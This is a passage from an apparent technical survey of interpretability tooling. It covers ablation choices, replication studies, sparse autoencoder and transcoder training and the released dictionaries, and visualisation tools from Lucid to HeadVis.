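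Some ablation choices follow from the claim being tested. A claim that a circuit is made of edges calls for ablating edges. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Zero ablation also tests the mechanism that makes GPT-2 expect a name, while mean ablation leaves that expectation in place and tests only how the model picks the right name. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same procedure, so readers can't assume a default.

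### Replication studies

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns interpretability research and fills in a checklist. They applied it to ten replications and ten open-ended studies by AI agents, and to ten repositories written by people. More than 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and checks on execution quality failed 60% of the time.

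This doesn't mean that nine in ten findings were wrong. One failed item was enough to count, the agent evaluated each project three times and kept any failure, and the checklist penalised repetitive code. The individual cases are more informative:

- An AI replication of a study on acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the report didn't mention this.
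- Another AI replication said its results strongly supported a circuit that had kept −4.2% of the model's performance.
- A human-written repository on erasing concepts from models lacked the code for its probes and its adversarial tests.
- A notebook in another human-written repository wouldn't open because of a missing bracket.

The full agent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when Bai and colleagues removed its access to the code or its ability to run it. The human judges needed an average of 2.2 hours per project, which helps explain why ordinary peer reviewers rarely do such evaluations.

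Evidence from machine learning as a whole favours publishing code, data and trained weights. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest AI agent reproduced 41% of papers that came with all three, 27% of those without weights and 12% of those without code. The three groups contain different papers, and a failure may be the agent's fault, so the rates don't estimate how many results are true. In *Mechanist* (2026), an AI system reproduced 16 recent interpretability papers on nine topics. People and Claude Opus 5 graded the attempts on their use of data, design, execution and analysis. The grades measure the quality of the attempts, not the share of original findings that held up.

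Small independent replications are becoming easier to run. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a tool by Zach Goldfine that helps coding agents replicate a paper's experiments on other models. Goldfine first used it for a draft replication of Anthropic's work on emotion concepts, on six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

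A self-described beginner tested Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which adjusts the logit lens for changes in how a model represents information from layer to layer. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the plain logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The author checked the code well. With the adjustment switched off, the Jacobian lens matched the logit lens exactly, and the gradients agreed with a direct numerical estimate. The gradient check needed 64-bit precision because 32-bit rounding hid part of the signal.

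The result is still weak evidence about larger models. The author used at most 150 text sequences to fit the lens, against about 1,000 in the original work, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2. One variant seemed to win at seven of the 11 layers, but its top guesses across 60 prompts came to only nine different tokens, all generic filler. The ranking metric had rewarded common tokens, and the author noticed only by reading the guesses.

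### A checklist

The first check takes a few lines. Here `original` is the Hugging Face model and `wrapped` is the same model in TransformerLens:

```python
ids = tok(prompt, return_tensors="pt").input_ids
with torch.no_grad():
    a = original(ids).logits.float().log_softmax(-1)
    b = wrapped(ids).float().log_softmax(-1)
print((a - b).abs().max())
```

Passing token numbers instead of text rules out a difference in tokenization. The code compares log-probabilities because centring the unembedding shifts the raw logits.

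- **Compare with the original.** Use prompts from the real experiment, including the longest, and judge the largest gap against the size of the effect under study.
- **Test the intervention.** Replacing an activation with its own value should change nothing. Then run a patch whose result follows from the architecture.
- **Fix the precision.** Repeat the main result in float32 if the model fits in memory, and report the number format, attention implementation and batch size.
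- **Pin the versions.** Record the exact releases of PyTorch, Transformers and the interpretability library, and the revision of the model's weights. Repeat the first two checks after every upgrade.
- **Publish the code and prompts.** Include the token positions, the source of the ablation values, the order of averaging and any examples left out.
- **Start from a clean installation.** Run the released code on another machine before publication, which will expose missing scripts and broken notebooks.

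## Software for training sparse dictionaries, and the dictionaries released

Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea called superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore has more latents than the activation it reconstructs has dimensions. Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls the de facto reference for that model, have 24,576 latents for a 768-dimensional residual stream. Training a full set of SAEs for a larger model takes so much compute that most researchers download an existing set.

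### The equations

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define an SAE by an encoder and a decoder. For an activation x:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder computes one number per latent, and the activation function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its number in f(x). Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many latents:

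L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

S is usually either the L1 norm (the sum of the latents' values) or the L0 norm (the number of active latents). A larger λ makes the dictionary sparser but its reconstruction of the activation less accurate.

Suppose a toy dictionary has three latents: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors and no bias, so the activation (3, 4) gives scores of 3, 4 and 5. C alone would rebuild the activation exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). But a plain ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, keeps all three, and the decoder returns (6, 8). The SAE has to set the scores for A and B to zero, and the main designs do this in different ways.

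The classic design uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. A bias of −4.5 on every latent sets A and B to zero but also cuts C from 5 to 0.5. Larger encoder weights can correct this at one strength of C, but not at every strength. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, so it also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. If C should be 5 and training minimises (5 − f)² + λf, the best activation is f = 5 − λ/2.

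TopK keeps the K largest scores and needs no penalty. With K = 1, it keeps C at its full value of 5. But every token gets the same number of latents, however simple or complex the text. BatchTopK sets only the average number per token. Suppose K = 2 and a batch has two tokens, with scores of (5, 4, 3) and (2, 0.2, 0.1). TopK keeps 5 and 4 for the first token and 2 and 0.2 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest scores overall: 5, 4, 3 and 2. A token's latents would then depend on the rest of the batch, so libraries convert a trained BatchTopK SAE to fixed thresholds.

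JumpReLU learns a threshold θ for each latent. Scores above θ pass unchanged and lower scores become zero, so a threshold of 4.5 also keeps C at 5. The penalty is λ times the L0 norm, which is the number of active latents. This number changes in jumps, so its gradient with respect to θ is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore uses an approximate gradient that treats each jump as having a small width.

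Matryoshka training changes the loss and works with several of these activation functions. It adds up the reconstruction errors of nested parts of the dictionary:

L = Σₘ ‖x − (W_dec[1:m] f[1:m] + b_dec)‖²

Here m might take the values 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The first 4,096 latents have to reconstruct the activations reasonably well on their own, which encourages them to represent general concepts. This reduces feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing wherever a more specific one already covers the general concept. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "snake" because the "snake" latent already includes the S direction. The drawbacks are slower training and more feature hedging, in which a latent in a narrow dictionary mixes several correlated concepts.

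SAELens is the most widely used training library, and its guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, classifies BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka BatchTopK as state of the art and L1 and TopK as legacy designs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reports that human raters found JumpReLU and TopK latents about equally interpretable, so the choice of design may matter less to someone reading latents than these labels suggest.

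### Transcoders and dictionaries across layers

A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

L = ‖MLP(x) − (W_dec f(x) + b_dec)‖² + λ S(f(x))

An SAE describes what an activation contains, while a transcoder also describes how the MLP computed it. Holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed makes the direct effect of one transcoder latent on the score of a later one linear, and attribution graphs rely on this linearity. A skip transcoder adds a term W_skip x to the prediction to capture the near-linear part of the MLP, leaving the latents to model the rest. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders on the same model and data, and found the transcoder latents significantly more interpretable. The skip term lowered the reconstruction error without affecting interpretability.

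A crosscoder is a single dictionary for activations from several layers or several models. It can use one latent to represent a concept that persists through four layers, whereas separate SAEs would need four latents. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) does the same for MLPs by mapping the MLP inputs of all layers to all the MLP outputs.

### From text to a trained dictionary

Three open-source libraries cover most of the training options:

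| | SAELens | dictionary_learning | sparsify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | TransformerLens or Hugging Face | nnsight | Hugging Face |
| Designs | L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and others | L1, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU | TopK SAEs and transcoders |
| Activations | computed during training, or stored first | kept in a memory buffer | computed during training |

Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin wrote SAELens. Marks, Karvonen and Mueller document dictionary_learning in *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*. They had also tried training a dictionary to turn an MLP's input into its output, which is the idea behind transcoders, and thought the results were decent but didn't pursue the idea. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI made sparsify, which *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*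 presents as a simple library with few options.

To collect activations, the user picks a model, a text dataset and a site in the model, such as the residual stream after one layer. SAELens advises TransformerLens users to load the model with `center_writing_weights=False`, because an SAE trained on centred activations might not fit the original model.

**Shuffling.** Tokens from one document have related activations, so a batch drawn from a single document would skew the dictionary towards that document's subject. dictionary_learning therefore fills a buffer with activations from many texts (30,000 in its example) and draws batches from the whole buffer. Once half the buffer has been used, it runs the model on new text to refill it. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million. They guessed that a perfect shuffle wouldn't help much but didn't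 test this.

Activations can be many times larger at one layer than at another. If they are ten times larger, the squared error is 100 times larger while the L0 norm stays the same, so the same sparsity coefficient λ has a hundredth of the influence. The usual remedy is to divide all activations at a site by one number s, chosen so that their mean squared norm is 1. Multiplying the biases and thresholds by s after training gives an SAE that works on raw activations.

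Gemma Scope used the Adam optimiser and batches of 4,096 activations to train its SAEs. After every step, the code rescaled each decoder direction to length 1. Otherwise, training an SAE with an L1 penalty could shrink the latents' values and lengthen the decoder directions, which would lower the penalty without making the latents sparser.

**Reviving dead latents.** A latent that never fires gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay dead. SAELens can raise the sparsity penalty gradually, so that latents have time to become useful for reconstruction before the penalty reaches full strength. dictionary_learning can reset dead latents at intervals. Another method adds a small auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

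In the dictionaries that Marks and colleagues released for Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model, only 12% to 45% of latents were alive. They counted a latent as alive if it fired at least once in 8,192 random tokens. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have about an 8% chance of passing this test, so some of the apparently dead latents may just fire rarely.

The standard evaluation of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reports the average L0 norm and two measures of accuracy. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation. The loss increase is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

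Some releases express the loss increase as a percentage recovered, which can sound better than it is:

recovered = (loss_zeroed − loss_SAE) / (loss_zeroed − loss_original)

For the last layer of Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues report 92% of the loss recovered and a loss increase of 0.55, which means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 42% (geometric mean). The 92% looks high because the baseline is zeroing the whole residual stream, which the two figures imply raises the loss by nearly 7.

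**Publishing.** SAELens can upload a set of SAEs to Hugging Face, with the hook point as the folder name and the training settings in a configuration file. This code loads an SAE for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B, where `resid` holds the residual stream after the layer with index 17:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    release="gemma-scope-2-4b-it-resid_post",
    sae_id="layer_17_width_16k_l0_medium",
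)
latents = sae.encode(resid)
rebuilt = sae.decode(latents)
```

The activations can come from TransformerLens, nnsight or an ordinary hook. SAELens can also load dictionaries from other libraries if someone has written a converter.

### Storage and memory

Gemma 2 2B has a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. One billion tokens in two-byte numbers therefore take up

10⁹ × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 TB

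per site. An SAE with 16,384 latents at that site has 2 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 75 million parameters, which take up 151 MB at the same precision. The activations are about 30,000 times larger. The ratio doesn't depend on the width of the model, because the width cancels: it is the number of tokens divided by twice the number of latents. Storing three sites in each of the model's 26 layers takes about 360 TB.

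sparsify avoids this by discarding activations after use. The disadvantage is that trying a second sparsity setting means running the language model again. Running Gemma 2 2B up to its middle layer takes very roughly 2 billion arithmetic operations per token, against less than half a billion for a training step of the 16,384-latent SAE, so most of the repeated work is in the language model. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than computing them once more. They add that the balance changes if disk space is limited or the settings are known in advance. A university group that wants one SAE should compute activations during training, while a laboratory that is sweeping over many settings should store them.

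Stored activations also have to load fast enough to keep up with training. Lieberum and colleagues could process a batch for an SAE with 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, but the disks must supply more than 1 GB per second for Gemma 2 9B. The team set up shared servers so that several training runs on activations from the same site in the model could use the same disk reads.

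GPU memory limits the training of large dictionaries. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B has 4.8 billion parameters. Ordinary 32-bit training with Adam needs about 16 bytes per parameter (for its value, its gradient and two running averages), or 77 GB, which nearly fills an 80 GB GPU before any data is loaded. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire reports training a dictionary of this size on a single GPU with low-precision arithmetic. The method works as long as the optimiser's running averages stay at higher precision. The tests covered one layer each of two small models.

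### Gemma Scope

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024, with SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and three layers of the 27B model. Most earlier published SAEs for models of this size covered a single layer. At each layer, Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, the MLP output and the attention heads' outputs before the model mixes them. The main release had over 400 SAEs with 30 million latents in total. Counting versions with different sparsity, there were more than 2,000 SAEs. The team used over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

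Some of their tests are still useful for choosing a dictionary. Errors in the residual stream damaged the model's predictions more than errors in an attention or MLP output, probably because every later layer depends on the stream. Running the SAEs in bfloat16 made almost no difference. Of the kinds of text tested, the SAEs did worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this was because the training text was mostly English.

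They also trained a series of SAEs on the same activations, with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 latents. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity, but some of the extra latents may come from feature splitting, where one latent in a narrow SAE becomes several specialised latents in a wide one. For example, a latent for "legal text" might become separate latents for contracts and court rulings. The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of how many concepts a model uses.

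### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, on 19 December 2025. It covers the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B parameters, ten models in all. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the project stored about 110 PB of data, five times as much as for the first release, and trained dictionaries with over a trillion parameters in total.

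| Dictionary | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| SAEs at three sites | four per model | 16k to 256k, and 1M for the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip | all | 16k, 256k | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders, with and without skip | four per model | 16k, 64k, 256k | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | four layers jointly | 64k to 1M | 50, 150 |
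| CLTs, 270M and 1B only | all layers jointly | 256k, 512k | 50, 150 |

The base version of the 27B model alone has 744 SAEs in the set that covers every layer. A single 256k-latent SAE on its residual stream has about 2.8 billion parameters, more than all of Gemma 2 2B. CLTs grow even faster, because latents at one layer can write to many later ones. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a CLT can connect 351 pairs of layers, counting each layer paired with itself, compared with 26 for separate transcoders.

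All the released dictionaries use JumpReLU and a form of Matryoshka loss. McDougall and colleagues replaced the plain L0 penalty with one that targets a chosen number of active latents, L*:

λ (2 / L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

They say this factor makes the gradient roughly match that of the plain penalty when the number of active latents is twice the target. The gradient is actually four times as large under the printed formula, so anyone who copies the formula may need a smaller λ. A second penalty discourages latents from firing on a large share of tokens.

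For the chat models, the team fine-tuned the base-model SAEs on conversations. The prompts came from two public datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the responses. Fine-tuning the existing SAEs is quicker than training new ones, and it lets researchers compare a latent with its counterpart in the base model.

The multi-layer dictionaries also started from single-layer ones. Joining SAEs from several layers produced many near-duplicates, because one concept often has a latent at each layer. The team therefore went through the layers in order and, for each latent it chose, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. During training, the target number of active latents started high and decreased over 50,000 steps.

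McDougall and colleagues report these results:

- As in the first release, reconstructing the residual stream cost the model more accuracy than reconstructing the other sites, although FVU was similar across sites.
- An aggressive version of the frequency penalty eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.
- Skip connections reduced the error of both transcoders and CLTs.
- On one prompt, CLTs needed fewer latents than ordinary transcoders to account for a given share of the influence in an attribution graph, and skip connections helped both.
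- Rarely active latents got slightly higher interpretability scores than frequent ones. Wider SAEs and those with more active latents rebuilt activations better without scoring noticeably worse.

To score a latent, a language model read passages where it fired and passages where it didn't, and wrote an explanation. A model then used the explanation to sort new passages into the two groups. A high score shows that the explanation predicts when the latent fires, but not that the latent affects the model's behavior. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) gives another reason for caution, reporting that dictionaries can score well even on networks that have learned nothing.

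The evaluation is limited for a release of this size. The paper's detailed plots of interpretability and sparsity are for the 1B model, and the paper doesn't compare the new SAEs with the old ones on a shared task. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality, which is why benchmarks such as SAEBench test SAEs on several tasks.

*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's informal post, recommends residual-stream SAEs with 262,144 latents and a medium L0 (30 to 60) for steering or finding latents linked to a behaviour. For attribution graphs, it recommends skip transcoders on every layer, perhaps with only 16,384 latents to save computation. In the post, "big" means an L0 of 90 to 150, but the equivalent label in Google's model card, *Gemma Scope 2*, covers 60 to 150. Each dictionary's `config.json` gives the exact L0. The card for the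 4B chat model also gives a loading example for layer 12, but that folder contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29.

### Dictionaries for other models

*Llama Scope* (2024) provides SAEs for several sites in Llama 3.1 8B, with millions of latents in total, to support the study of circuits. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, from January 2025, adds a much larger model but covers only one layer of each model. Goodfire trained its SAEs on chat data and tested them by steering a model and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how well it kept up a style such as talking like a pirate.

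*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is the closest counterpart to Gemma Scope. Its 544 SAEs cover every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. All are TopK SAEs on the residual stream, with 50 or 100 active latents. The release has no transcoders, so it suits steering and classification better than tracing circuits. In one example, a model answering in English slipped into Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty response, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the model stayed in English.

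Smaller groups have covered other recent models:

| Release | Models | Layers | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | one each | – |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | all | 32k to 128k |
| David Chanin | Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B | one each | 65k, 131k |
| David Chanin | Qwen 3.5 0.8B and 4B | one each | 65k |
| Decode Research | OLMo 3 7B | three | 65k |
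| Bartosz Cywinski | OLMo 3 32B | one | 131k |

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) announced the models on 2 April, and Lin and Chanin's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (2026) listed SAEs for three of them about two months later, on 9 June. The full suite for Gemma 3 had taken about nine months. A dictionary for one middle layer is enough to steer a model or look for latents linked to a behaviour, but an attribution graph needs transcoders throughout the network. Decode Research's *Olmo-3 SAEs for use with the SAELens library* covers layers 4, 16 and 28 of OLMo 3 7B, which at least allows a comparison of early, middle and late layers. Individuals also publish SAEs, such as dams2005's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* for the reasoning version of the same model.

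### What a download fixes in advance

Someone who uses a released dictionary accepts its makers' choices of model, layer, width, sparsity and training data. Using it with the wrong model or layer can go unnoticed. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so an SAE for layer 17 accepts activations from layer 16 and returns plausible latents. The SAELens registry page *qwen3.5-27b* helps by giving each SAE's hook point in both TransformerLens and Hugging Face names. Measuring the FVU on a few pages of ordinary text and comparing it with the published figure should catch a gross error.

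Using a base model's SAE on the model's chat version is a milder mismatch. Lieberum and colleagues ran both kinds of SAE on responses from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and the base SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs compared less well on FVU, which suggests that they missed some chat-specific information that has little effect on next-token prediction. The comparison also favoured the base SAEs, because the team trained the chat SAEs on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting, not on conversations. For work on refusals or jailbreaks, the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are a safer choice.

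A dictionary's width and sparsity affect which concepts get their own latent. If a search for a "deception" latent fails in a 16k SAE, the concept may still appear in a 256k one, or several latents may share it. Failing to find a latent in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

The choice of training data is the hardest to check. Qwen-Scope used in-house pretraining data, so outsiders can't reproduce its SAEs or search the text for the source of an odd latent. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the beginning-of-text token from training, and the Qwen team filtered out extremely large activations, which often came from the first token. Latents at those positions are unreliable, and a plot that includes them can be badly misleading.

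Documentation is uneven. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists the training details stated in several SAE releases for the Pythia models. Two from EleutherAI report 8.2 billion training tokens, and a third gives no figure. Another release reports 2 billion, which matches the 120,000 steps of 16,384 activations (1.97 billion in total) in its configuration file. Its training texts were only 128 tokens long, so latents that depend on distant context had little chance to form. Licences also vary. Gemma Scope 2 allows reuse with attribution, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with their author's permission.

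### Neurons as an alternative

The full title of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise". If a latent does the same thing as a single MLP neuron, the researcher could have studied that neuron without training a transcoder. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and finds that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Tigges is also a developer of SAELens.

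Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata reports that almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but that 99% to 100% were after later improvements in architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the result doesn't show whether the same is true of language models.

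Using neurons requires no training run and introduces no reconstruction error, and every user of a model gets the same ones. But neurons exist only inside MLPs, so they can't directly replace an SAE on the residual stream or attention outputs. The case against learned dictionaries is therefore strongest for transcoders, and it is worth trying the same analysis on the MLP's own neurons before training one.

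## Visual interfaces from Lucid to CircuitsVis

Latents in a dictionary and neurons in an MLP are identified only by number. To get a first idea of what one responds to, researchers usually look at a picture or a page of examples. Pictures and examples each leave out a different part of the model's behaviour.

### Optimising an image

A researcher can compute an image that activates a chosen neuron in a vision model as strongly as possible. Lucid, a TensorFlow library from 2018, made this routine. Its version 0.3 gave users one interface to 27 vision models, according to *Lucid Modelzoo*. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) traces the method back to DeepDream, a 2015 Google program known for its psychedelic pictures.

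The software starts from random noise x, measures the activation a(x) and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) usually maximises a whole channel, which is one neuron applied at every position in the image, so a(x) combines the channel's activations over all positions.

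On its own, this procedure produces noise. The image fills with fine repeating patterns that excite the neuron strongly but don't occur in photographs. Olah and colleagues suspect that the network's downsampling steps are partly responsible, because they leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They describe three families of remedies, called regularisers:

- **Frequency penalties** discourage differences between neighbouring pixels. The software maximises a(x) − λ Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², summed over neighbouring pixels i and j, or blurs the image at each step. Both also weaken real edges.
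- **Transformation robustness** means randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up.
- **Learned priors** restrict the search to images that a generative model considers realistic. The results look most like photographs, but it may be unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generative model.

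An invented example shows why shifting works. Suppose a neuron reads four pixels with weights (2, 0, 2, 0). A flat patch (1, 1, 1, 1) and a fine stripe (1, −1, 1, −1) both score 4. After a shift of one pixel, the flat patch still scores 4, but the stripe becomes (−1, 1, −1, 1) and scores −4. The stripe's average score across the two positions is 0, so adding it to the image no longer raises the neuron's average score.

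Olah and colleagues optimised each image for 2,560 steps, shifting it by up to 16 pixels and rotating it by up to 5 degrees. They also optimised the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, which reduced the noise further.

A single optimised image can still suggest too narrow a meaning. For one channel of the image model InceptionV1, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel responded to fur texture. The photographs that activated the channel supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

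### Activation Atlases and Microscope

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) created an overview of a layer, which a picture of one neuron cannot give. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, they ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and kept the activation vector at one random position in each. They used the UMAP algorithm to place the vectors on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell and optimised an image for each average.

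The atlas suggested that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. Pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Carter and colleagues tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two in five photographs, or one in two when the team used the best corner and size for each photograph. The team chose the patches by hand and tested only one model, so the rate doesn't show how often an atlas leads to a correct guess.

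The map can mislead. An average may blend two groups of activations into something the network rarely computes, and a smooth path across the map may not be smooth in the original space. Changing the UMAP settings or grid size can also change the map. Atlases of two similar models are hard to compare because matching concepts land in different places.

OpenAI Microscope, released in April 2020, published ready-made visualisations of every important neuron in eight vision models. For each unit, InfoQ (2020) lists optimised images, dataset images that strongly activate it and plots of its response to families of synthetic images. Computing such a collection can take hundreds of GPU hours. OpenAI's *Microscope* emphasises that every neuron has its own link. If a researcher claims that a car detector combines a wheel detector and a window detector, readers can open all three to assess the claim.

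### From pixels to text

Gradient ascent works on images because the software can change a pixel slightly. It can't do the same to a token, since nothing in the vocabulary lies 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". The optimiser could adjust the token's embedding instead, but the resulting vector would usually match no real token. Some researchers have still tried to synthesise text, as *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) does for BERT, an early language model from Google, but most tools show real text.

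*BertViz* draws attention as lines between tokens and runs in a notebook. Its head view shows selected heads in one layer, and its model view shows all heads in all layers, or 144 small diagrams for GPT-2 small.

The strength of a line can mislead because a head's output also depends on the value vectors it copies. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, and their value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (5, 0). The first token contributes (0.09, 0) and the second (0.5, 0), so the token with the fainter line contributes more than five times as much. The strongest line may also lead to the first token in the sequence, which many heads attend to by default.

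Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope lists the dataset passages that most strongly activated each MLP neuron in a set of language models.

Researchers who want their own displays face a practical problem: they work in Python, while interactive web graphics use JavaScript. Anthropic's *PySvelte* connected the two by turning each JavaScript component into a Python function. Its main example was an interactive view of attention patterns. Outsiders soon reused the code, and *Unseal*, another interpretability library, ran its displays on a modified copy. TransformerLensOrg's *CircuitsVis*, which Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda wrote in 2023, descends from PySvelte but uses React, a different JavaScript framework. With the TransformerLens `model`, `clean` and `cache` from the earlier patching example, this code displays all 12 attention patterns in the sixth layer:

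```python
from circuitsvis.attention import attention_patterns

attention_patterns(
    tokens=model.to_str_tokens(clean),
    attention=cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"][0],
)
```

Another function, `colored_tokens`, shades each token according to a number, such as a latent's activation or the effect of patching at that position.

### The dashboard for a latent

Researchers who study sparse dictionaries usually inspect a latent on a page called a dashboard. McDougall (2024), in *SAE Visualizer*, provides a public version of the design Anthropic used. A user can open the page for one latent, or enter a prompt and see which latents score highest on it. A typical dashboard has three main parts:

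- **Top examples** are the passages on which the latent fired most strongly, with the tokens shaded by activation.
- **The activation histogram** shows how often the latent fires at each strength over a large sample of text.
- **Promoted tokens** are those whose logits the latent raises most directly. The software multiplies the unembedding matrix W_U by the latent's decoder direction d and lists the largest entries of W_U d.

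If d = (1, 2) and the row of W_U for "Paris" is (2, 1), the score for "Paris" is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. This calculation skips every later layer, so it is little help in understanding an early-layer latent that mainly affects other components.

Top examples show only a tiny part of a latent's activity. If a latent fires on 1% of a million tokens, a page with its top 20 examples shows 0.2% of its 10,000 activations. Suppose another latent fires 100 times on song titles, at a strength of about 9, and 900 times on dates, at about 1.5. Its top 20 examples will all be song titles, even though dates account for 90% of its activations and more of its total strength (1,350 against 900). The histogram would show the large group of weak activations, but not what they have in common.

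### HeadVis

An attention head is harder to display than a latent because each of its attention weights involves two tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool Anthropic released for visualizing heads in May 2026. The user first picks a head with the help of a metric such as the induction score, which finds heads that attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The head's page shows its attention on many passages and lists the query and key tokens with the highest average attention. It also plots the head's internal activations along their directions of greatest variation, found by principal component analysis (PCA).

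Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that they already knew helped to measure the width of a line of text. They found that the head also linked the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year, attending from "776" to "1" in 1776. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the PCA plots. For another head, which helps to select answers to multiple-choice questions, the plots showed one continuous cloud, which left open whether that head had one behaviour or several.

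Even in the clear case, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986 when Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed prompt. The examples had suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999.

On 9 June 2026, Lin and Chanin announced that Neuronpedia, which also hosts latent dashboards, had added HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models. A "finder" lists the heads that score highest on a chosen metric, so users don't have to browse through all 5,120 heads in a model such as Llama 3.3 70B.

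### Different datasets, different meanings

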